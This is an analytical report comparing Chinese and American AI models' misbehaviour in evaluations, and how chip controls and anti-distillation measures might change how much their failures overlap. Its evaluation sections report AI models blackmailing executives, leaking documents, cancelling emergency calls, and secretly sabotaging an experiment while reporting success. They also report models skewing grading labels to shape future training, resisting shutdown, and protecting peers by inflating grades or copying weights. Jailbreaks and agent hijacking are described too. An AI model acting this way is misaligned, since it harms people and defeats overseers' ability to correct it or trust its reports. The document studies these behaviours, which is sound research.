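In May 2026, *From 8B to Frontier* reran the scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, although only ten of the models went through all three. It also varied the instructions, for example by adding a rule against endangering people or by telling the model that nobody would review its actions. These are the rates with the ordinary instructions:

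| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Cancelling the emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71% | Not given | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did better than those of most other developers. American models seem to have improved while Chinese ones haven't, but there are exceptions in both countries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly as DeepSeek's models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 almost never cancelled the emergency call.

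Safety training is the most likely reason for the difference. In this rerun, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 1%. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in 96% of Anthropic's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had models that blackmailed about as often as DeepSeek's, and they seem to have trained this behaviour away within about a year. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, blackmailed in 95% of runs, but in only 10% when the instructions included the safety rule. Its tendency to blackmail therefore seems easy to suppress, though V4 Pro still blackmailed in 64% of runs with the same rule.

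The tests may also measure how well a model recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs, and Anthropic had published the scenario and its code a year earlier. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% when it said it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, which raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. If that holds for other models, recognising the test explains some, but not most, of the improvement.

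Like average exam scores, these rates don't show whether two models fail in the same cases. For now, a buyer can reasonably prefer using Claude or GPT to check DeepSeek over using DeepSeek to check them. But a model that won't blackmail anyone may still fail to report another model that does.

### Sabotage, fraud and biased grading

Lynch and colleagues also wrote new scenarios and included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 among the models they tested. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. In the run they describe in most detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. In another scenario, the founder of a failed start-up asks the agent to tidy up files that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself.

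A third test uses models as judges. Each judge reads a transcript in which Claude refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, and must label it "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label is "non-compliant", but the prompt includes a warning that developers will use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse. The table's first three columns show the number of runs out of 20, and the last shows a share of 90 calls.

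| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference without permission | Falsified company records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 74% |

Each of the three main failures was worst in a different company's model, which is the best evidence here that lineages misbehave in different ways. But the differences don't separate Chinese models from Western ones. DeepSeek and Kimi readily falsified records, and so did xAI's Grok 4.3 (19 runs) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (17 runs). The models did this at a user's request, so it reflects a weak safeguard against harmful requests rather than a goal of the model's own.

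The labelling result looks much more like a disposition. When the prompt said that developers would train against "compliant" transcripts instead, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, even though the transcripts and correct label were the same. It was evidently choosing labels for their effect on future models. A company that uses Claude to grade Claude could therefore miss refusals that a DeepSeek judge would usually report. GPT-5.5 or Gemini would report them too, so the judge has to come from outside Anthropic but not necessarily from China.

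Kimi K2.6 doesn't seem to have picked up this habit, even though Moonshot allegedly collected Claude's answers. That fits the idea that a student model mostly inherits traits that appear in its teacher's ordinary answers.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They chose the labelling transcripts around issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, and they developed the other scenarios mainly against Claude, Gemini and GPT models. A fairer test would also include issues on which DeepSeek might skew its labels, most obviously Chinese politics.

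### Resisting shutdown and protecting other models

Evidence that models resist being switched off is patchy. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions after being asked to shut down. A prompt telling models to comply reduced the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The review argues that most of the results for the other twelve models count against widespread resistance. Since models from two American companies differed this much, country of origin does little to explain resistance.

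Protecting other models is more relevant to mixed systems, because a model that protects another is no use as its supervisor. Yujin Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models for this behaviour, three of them Chinese (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), all seven protected their peers at significant rates. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another agent's work and had information that a low score would get the agent shut down. In others, it managed a server that held the other agent's weights. Models inflated grades, switched off the shutdown setting or copied the weights elsewhere to preserve them.

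*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of these models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, with 50 runs in each condition. Models again did more for an agent when company records described it as a good colleague, but the replication did not confirm the size of this effect. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 points, and Potter's team also got different results when it reran that model.

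The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in that test protected the human about as much as the AI, so they seem to be lenient towards colleagues in general rather than loyal to other AIs. This makes collusion less of a worry, but a model that will bend the rules for a human will probably also do so for a rival company's agent, in which case having Kimi review Claude wouldn't remove the problem. A direct test would vary only the developer of the agent under review.

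This habit may come from training data, since people also go easy on colleagues whose jobs are at risk, and models from both countries were trained on a great deal of text by and about such people. The scenario also contributes, because it attaches a drastic penalty to a low grade. The amount of reasoning matters too, but its effect does not depend on the model's country of origin. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash copied the weights to safety more often, while the Chinese Kimi K2.5 and the American GPT-5.2 did so less often.

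Post-training may change the form of misbehaviour more than the amount. The replication tested Olmo 3 7B, a small American model, at three stages of post-training. Its combined misbehaviour score hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.5 and then to 15.1, but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 and behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Although this is only one model, the result is a reason for caution about comparing countries by the rate of a single well-known misbehaviour, because a developer could train that behaviour away without removing the underlying tendency.

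### Emergent misalignment

The tests described so far leave the models unchanged, but in early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, yet some of the resulting models gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, most strongly in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

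An elaborate scenario is a less likely explanation for this similarity, because the researchers asked simple, open-ended questions. The training examples also had to imply bad intent, since the effect did not appear when the user in them asked for insecure code for a security class. A plausible explanation is that both models had learned from human writing what a malicious character is like, and that rewarding one kind of malicious act made them more likely to act like that character in other ways. If so, the common cause is pretraining on human text, which neither country's developers can avoid.

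Chinese and American models therefore seem to have the same weak point. Each would need its own bad training data to fail, so they won't necessarily fail together. But they could if two companies used the same flawed dataset or both rewarded the same kind of cheating on coding tasks.

### Jailbreaks, hijacking and the evaluator's interest

Chinese and American models differ most in tests of misuse. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

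The same DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to fall for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

CAISI isn't a neutral evaluator. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Some of the tests are also private, so outsiders can't repeat them.

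That is a reason to be careful with the numbers, but not to dismiss them. When Liu and colleagues, who have no such role, reworded refused requests, Claude and Gemini were the only models that had refused often and kept refusing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reflects well on a Chinese company, Zhipu. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against its model, which also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. American closed models resisted attacks tailored to them for longer, but the result shows that a Chinese developer can build much stronger safeguards than DeepSeek's.

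GLM-5.2's safeguards had large gaps as well. It never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI and its British counterpart later found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting similar hacking tasks.

In its GLM assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models from their published weights but tested the American ones as customers get them, with filters included. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get, but it doesn't show whether Claude without its filters is more cautious than GLM. Filters probably can't explain the whole gap between American and Chinese models in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights.

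The models' ages could also affect the comparison. CAISI (2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. If its safety training is behind by a similar amount, the fair comparison is with an older American model. In mid-2025, the best American models still blackmailed executives in simulated tests.

Results for European models also count against a purely Chinese explanation. Quelle and colleagues also scored models on state propaganda, excluding claims that fact-checks had found true. Mistral's models wrote posts that kept or strengthened the claim more than 87% of the time, compared with 62% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 67% for V4 Flash, 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13% for Claude Opus 5. The smaller Mistral models often invented details that made a claim worse, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

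A model that gives in to a jailbreak or a hijacker is carrying out somebody else's goal, so these tests provide little evidence of what it would do unprompted. The political results come closer to showing a difference in values. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones did. But a model's political answers can depend heavily on the language used. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, which looks more like a rule for Chinese-language users than a general outlook.

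Chinese institutes also run comparisons. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed Chinese and American models on risks such as hacking, deception and self-replication, and reported that none had crossed its red lines. Most fell into its warning zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models for deception or self-replication. The laboratory develops models itself, so it has an interest in the results too. Its general conclusions and CAISI's can both be right, because a model can be easy to misuse without being capable enough to cross a red line.

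### Do models converge on the same values?

Conduct under pressure is one way to look for dispositions. Another is to ask models what they prefer. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a score, or utility, to each outcome. In their method, the probability that a model prefers outcome A to outcome B is

P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t²))

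where a and b are the average utilities of the two outcomes, s and t measure how much the model's judgment of each varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If a is 1 point higher than b and the variation under the square root adds up to 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. If a single set of scores predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are consistent.

Larger models' preferences were more consistent and more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that similar training data could be the reason. If the pattern holds for today's models, the preferences of Chinese and American models will grow more alike as the models become more capable. As with shared errors, a second lineage would then become less useful.

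The main reply is that forced choices can create preferences that a model doesn't otherwise have. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 that small differences in how researchers present questions can change results about models' cultural values. Random variation of this kind would make models look less alike, so it can't explain convergence. A shared habit could explain it, such as picking whichever option sounds more responsible, which post-training teaches in both countries.

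Studies of ideology find differences by country. Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked Chinese and Western models to describe well-known political figures and rated how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the developer's region and the language of the question, and Western models also differed among themselves. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that Chinese models gave largely American answers to general moral questions. These findings are compatible because developers can give models different opinions about politicians without changing their views on lying or loyalty.

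A model's stated values are a poor guide to its behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, models often described blackmail or leaking as unethical and then did it. When Kimi K2.5 protected another agent in the replication, it nearly always noted in its reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions, then justified the act. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 might both say on a questionnaire that blackmail is wrong, but with the ordinary instructions one blackmailed the executive in 95% of runs and the other never did.

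## Whether technological separation would make the lineages more independent

Chinese and American developers train on many of the same web pages and read the same papers, and several Chinese companies have allegedly trained on the same American models' answers. During 2026, Washington and the American AI companies began closing some of these routes. The usual name for this deliberate separation of the two countries' technology is decoupling, and it covers limits on chips, access, data and trade. Nobody is pursuing it to make models fail differently, but it might have that side effect. The argument that it will goes:

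1. Decoupling removes inputs that Chinese and American models share.
2. Models with fewer shared inputs fail together less often.
3. Nothing else keeps the models alike.

The trouble starts with which inputs are going. Most of what the models have in common comes through routes that nobody is closing.

| Route | Situation in early December 2026 | What it contributes to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced American chips | Mostly closed | Size and speed of training |
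| American chips rented abroad | Closing | Size and speed of training |
| Answers from closed American models | Harder to collect | Skills and habits from post-training |
| The open web | Open | Most pretraining text |
| Papers and published designs | Open | Architecture and training methods |
| Open weights | Open in both directions | Everything the original model learned |

### Chips

Nvidia has needed a licence to ship its H100 chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell the newer H200 to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. According to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,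 chip sales* (Eastland), Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November, this has required a licence above a certain amount of computing power. The Business Times puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. These figures can both be right if one of the newer chips has the computing power of 2.3 H100s. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. According to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, the Commerce Department blacklisted the subsidiary a few days after the rule took effect over the risk that it would divert chips, which Alibaba says it has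 never done. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass.

The chip shortage is already affecting developers' plans. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, missed its November date and may slip into 2027, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. In the short run, the shortage may preserve whatever Chinese and Western models already share, because a developer that lacks the chips for a new pretraining run keeps building on its existing model.

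Chinese chips are the obvious replacement for Nvidia's. Uren (2026) writes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend processors, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, though it uses Huawei's to answer queries. This account does not come from DeepSeek. Zhipu is also working with Huawei on Ascend systems, but that doesn't mean it has trained a flagship model on them. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

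A shortage of chips can affect what a model learns from, although using a different chip doesn't change the text it is trained on. Uren cites a Chinese blogger who blames limited computing power and cash for V4 being a text-only model. If that's right, limited resources kept pictures out of V4's training. A shortage also gives companies more reason to train on the answers of other companies' models, since this takes less computing power than learning a skill by trial and error. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip smuggling and remote access as responses to a growing deficit in computing power. Distillation is another way to cope with that deficit. Chip controls therefore give Chinese companies more reason to copy American models, which the defences against distillation are meant to prevent.

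### Distillation policy

The US government has mostly condemned distillation so far. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren calls these steps reasonable but doubts they will stop the campaigns, and notes that the memorandum didn't mention chip controls.

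The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it. The US did impose sanctions in an AI case on 19 October, but that case concerned secrets stolen by a former Google engineer (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

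The American companies have done more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that its defences cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by 90% to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans, caps or bills persistent abusers. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

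Even a cut of this size could leave a lot of training data. In its September report, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns. A 90% cut would leave about 20 million, more than the 16 million it reported in February, which Lambert thought were enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. A 99% cut would leave about 2 million. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentages refer to harvested data rather than exchanges. Anthropic can also count only the campaigns it detects, so its count would fall if a distiller learned to evade detection. Companies can keep using the answers they have already collected.

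China's commerce ministry said in July that "many US AI companies have distilled Chinese models", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). If so, the copying goes both ways, and keeping Chinese customers away from Claude does not stop American developers from training on Chinese models' answers.

### What happened when Claude became harder to copy

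Anthropic's crackdown is a natural experiment because it made one important teacher model much less available while most other things stayed the same. Chinese companies reportedly found new American teachers instead of doing without them, which suggests that the crackdown did not make their models more independent.

| Period | Alleged student | Alleged teacher | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | Moonshot, among others | Claude | Anthropic |
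| From July | People connected with Moonshot | OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| Autumn | DeepSeek and Moonshot | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship | The Information, citing anonymous sources |
| By late November | Moonshot | Google's and Meta's models | Reuters, citing an anonymous source |

NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* cites a report by The Information that Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's outputs for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as did DeepSeek for an October update of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that, according to sources, Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. After OpenAI's models also became harder to copy, Moonshot allegedly turned to Google and Meta.

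Nobody has published logs or training data to support the Astra story, and none of the three companies immediately commented on it. The dates don't show a clear switch from Claude to Astra either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* traces the earliest activity to the first week of July, when Moonshot was allegedly still collecting Claude's answers, so Moonshot may have used both models all along. DeepSeek released its update on 17 October, five days after Anthropic announced its results. If DeepSeek switched to Astra because of Claude's defences, those defences must have started working well before the announcement.

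If the reports are right, blocking a Chinese lab's access to one American model changes which American model its own resembles. Kimi would pick up fewer of Claude's habits and more of GPT's, and later some of Gemini's. That would help customers who use Kimi to review Claude's code and hurt those who use it to review GPT's. These customers wouldn't know about the change, because Moonshot doesn't disclose which models Kimi learns from. DeepSeek and Kimi may also have become more like each other, because both learned from Astra in the same few months.

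But changing teachers can slow a company down. The people who spoke to Reuters said that the safeguards had slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot. If Google and Meta follow Anthropic's example, Chinese companies will have to rely on open-weight models, on one another, or on reinforcement learning without a teacher. Nobody can take back weights that are already public, so Chinese companies will still be able to learn from some American models whatever the US government does.

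### How much agreement would go away?

Older exam results show that the models on the Helm leaderboard already shared many errors before the large campaigns alleged in 2026. This suggests that ending the campaigns would at best undo whatever similarity the campaigns have added.

The effect could be larger if the older models had already learned from ChatGPT's answers through public datasets. It might also be larger in coding and tool use, which the alleged campaigns targeted and Helm's exams don't test. But pretraining text, which nobody is restricting, could account for much of the rest.

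Separation could also make the models look more independent than they are. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and less accurate models tend to share fewer errors. Error agreement could therefore fall even if the Chinese models caught no more of the American models' mistakes.

### Pressures that separation leaves in place

Companies in both countries sell coding agents, compete on the same benchmarks, and use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests. If distillation gets harder, Chinese companies will presumably do more reinforcement learning, since it doesn't need a teacher model. This wouldn't guarantee more independence, because developers who use similar problems and tests will leave similar mistakes uncorrected.

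Suppose two models each fail on 10% of tasks. On 2% of tasks, both fail because of a shared flaw that the usual tests miss, and their other failures are unrelated. They then fail together on about 2.7% of tasks, and the correlation between their failures is 0.18. If more training removes every failure that the tests can catch, both models fail only on the same 2% of tasks, so the correlation rises to 1. Both models have improved and joint failures have fallen, but the second model no longer succeeds on any task that the first fails. Before the extra training, it succeeded on almost three quarters of such tasks.

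Real training won't go that far, but the example shows one reason better models might share more of their remaining errors. Developers would only need similar ideas about what to test, even if they had no contact with each other.

Separation from America could also push Chinese companies closer together. They already copy one another's designs within months. If they all train on Huawei's chips, they will all have reason to choose designs that suit those chips. If they lose access to American models as teachers, the best available replacements may be each other's open models, and preliminary evidence suggests that Alibaba has already learned from DeepSeek-R1. Smaller developers that can't get enough computing power may give up pretraining and build on a rival's weights. Chinese and American models could then differ more from each other while the models within each country become more alike,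 which would make a vote among four Chinese models less informative than it is now.

### Diversity and shared safety work

Safety methods spread through the same papers, published tests and open models as other AI techniques. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models almost never resort to blackmail in the simulated tests, while DeepSeek's still do. If better safety training is the reason, DeepSeek would benefit from learning how it works. A separation that extended to safety research would make it harder for DeepSeek to do so.

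The current measures target chips, accounts and purchases, not safety papers, but there are small signs of exclusion. A House bill introduced in October would have NIST, the US standards agency, work with industry on voluntary standards for protecting models and for using AI in cyber defence. The bill's definition of industry excludes companies headquartered in China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Chinese developers therefore couldn't help write the standards, though they could still follow them because NIST would publish them.

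Separation can also stop people from using whatever independence exists. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI. Those agencies can no longer use Qwen or Kimi to check a Western model's answers, however different the models' mistakes are. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue.

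Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem because it spreads dangerous abilities without matching safeguards. Its example is GLM-5.3, which US government evaluators judged the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. This is a good reason to protect Claude's reasoning, but not to withhold safety methods. A company can stop rivals from collecting its model's answers for training and still publish how it trained the model not to blackmail people.

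Sharing those methods has a price too, since two models that depend on the same safety technique may fail when it does. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the numbers. If two models fail at different rates, p and q, the formula for joint failure becomes

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table assumes an American model that fails on 1% of cases and a Chinese model that checks it.

| Chinese model's failure rate | Correlation | Both fail |
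|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.44% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.70% |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.51% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.27% |

If separation raised the Chinese model's failure rate from 1% to 2% and cut the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3, the pair would be slightly safer. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.2 for the pair to be as safe as before, and anyone using the Chinese model alone would face five times as many failures.

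### What to measure by 2028

Researchers could measure the effect of separation by choosing a set of tests now and repeating them until the end of 2028. The set should include exam questions with expert-checked answers, programs with planted flaws, and agent scenarios that developers haven't seen. On each test, they would compare Chinese-American, American-American and Chinese-Chinese pairs of models with similar accuracy. A change of 10 points in error agreement is a sensible threshold, since the older exam results suggest that the effect of country is at most about that large.

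| Outcome | Chinese-American pairs | Chinese-Chinese pairs | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation works | Agreement falls at least 10 points relative to American-American pairs | Little change | Joint failures fall too |
| Teachers change | Agreement falls with one American company and rises with another | Rises where companies share a teacher | Different likely teachers for successive versions |
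| Two national families | Falls at least 10 points | Rises at least 10 points | More Chinese models with common weights |
| Convergence | Stays level or rises | Stays level or rises | No drop even for companies that stop using American answers |
| China falls behind | Falls only if accuracy is ignored | Little change | Chinese models catch no more American mistakes |

For the next year or so, Chinese companies seem most likely to switch to different teacher models, because they can still access several strong American ones. Separate Chinese and American model families become more likely if American companies all protect their models as Anthropic has and Chinese companies learn to train flagship models on domestic chips. Researchers will be able to tell these outcomes apart much more easily if Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. If they stop, outsiders will have to test the hosted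 services, where they can't be sure which company's model is answering.
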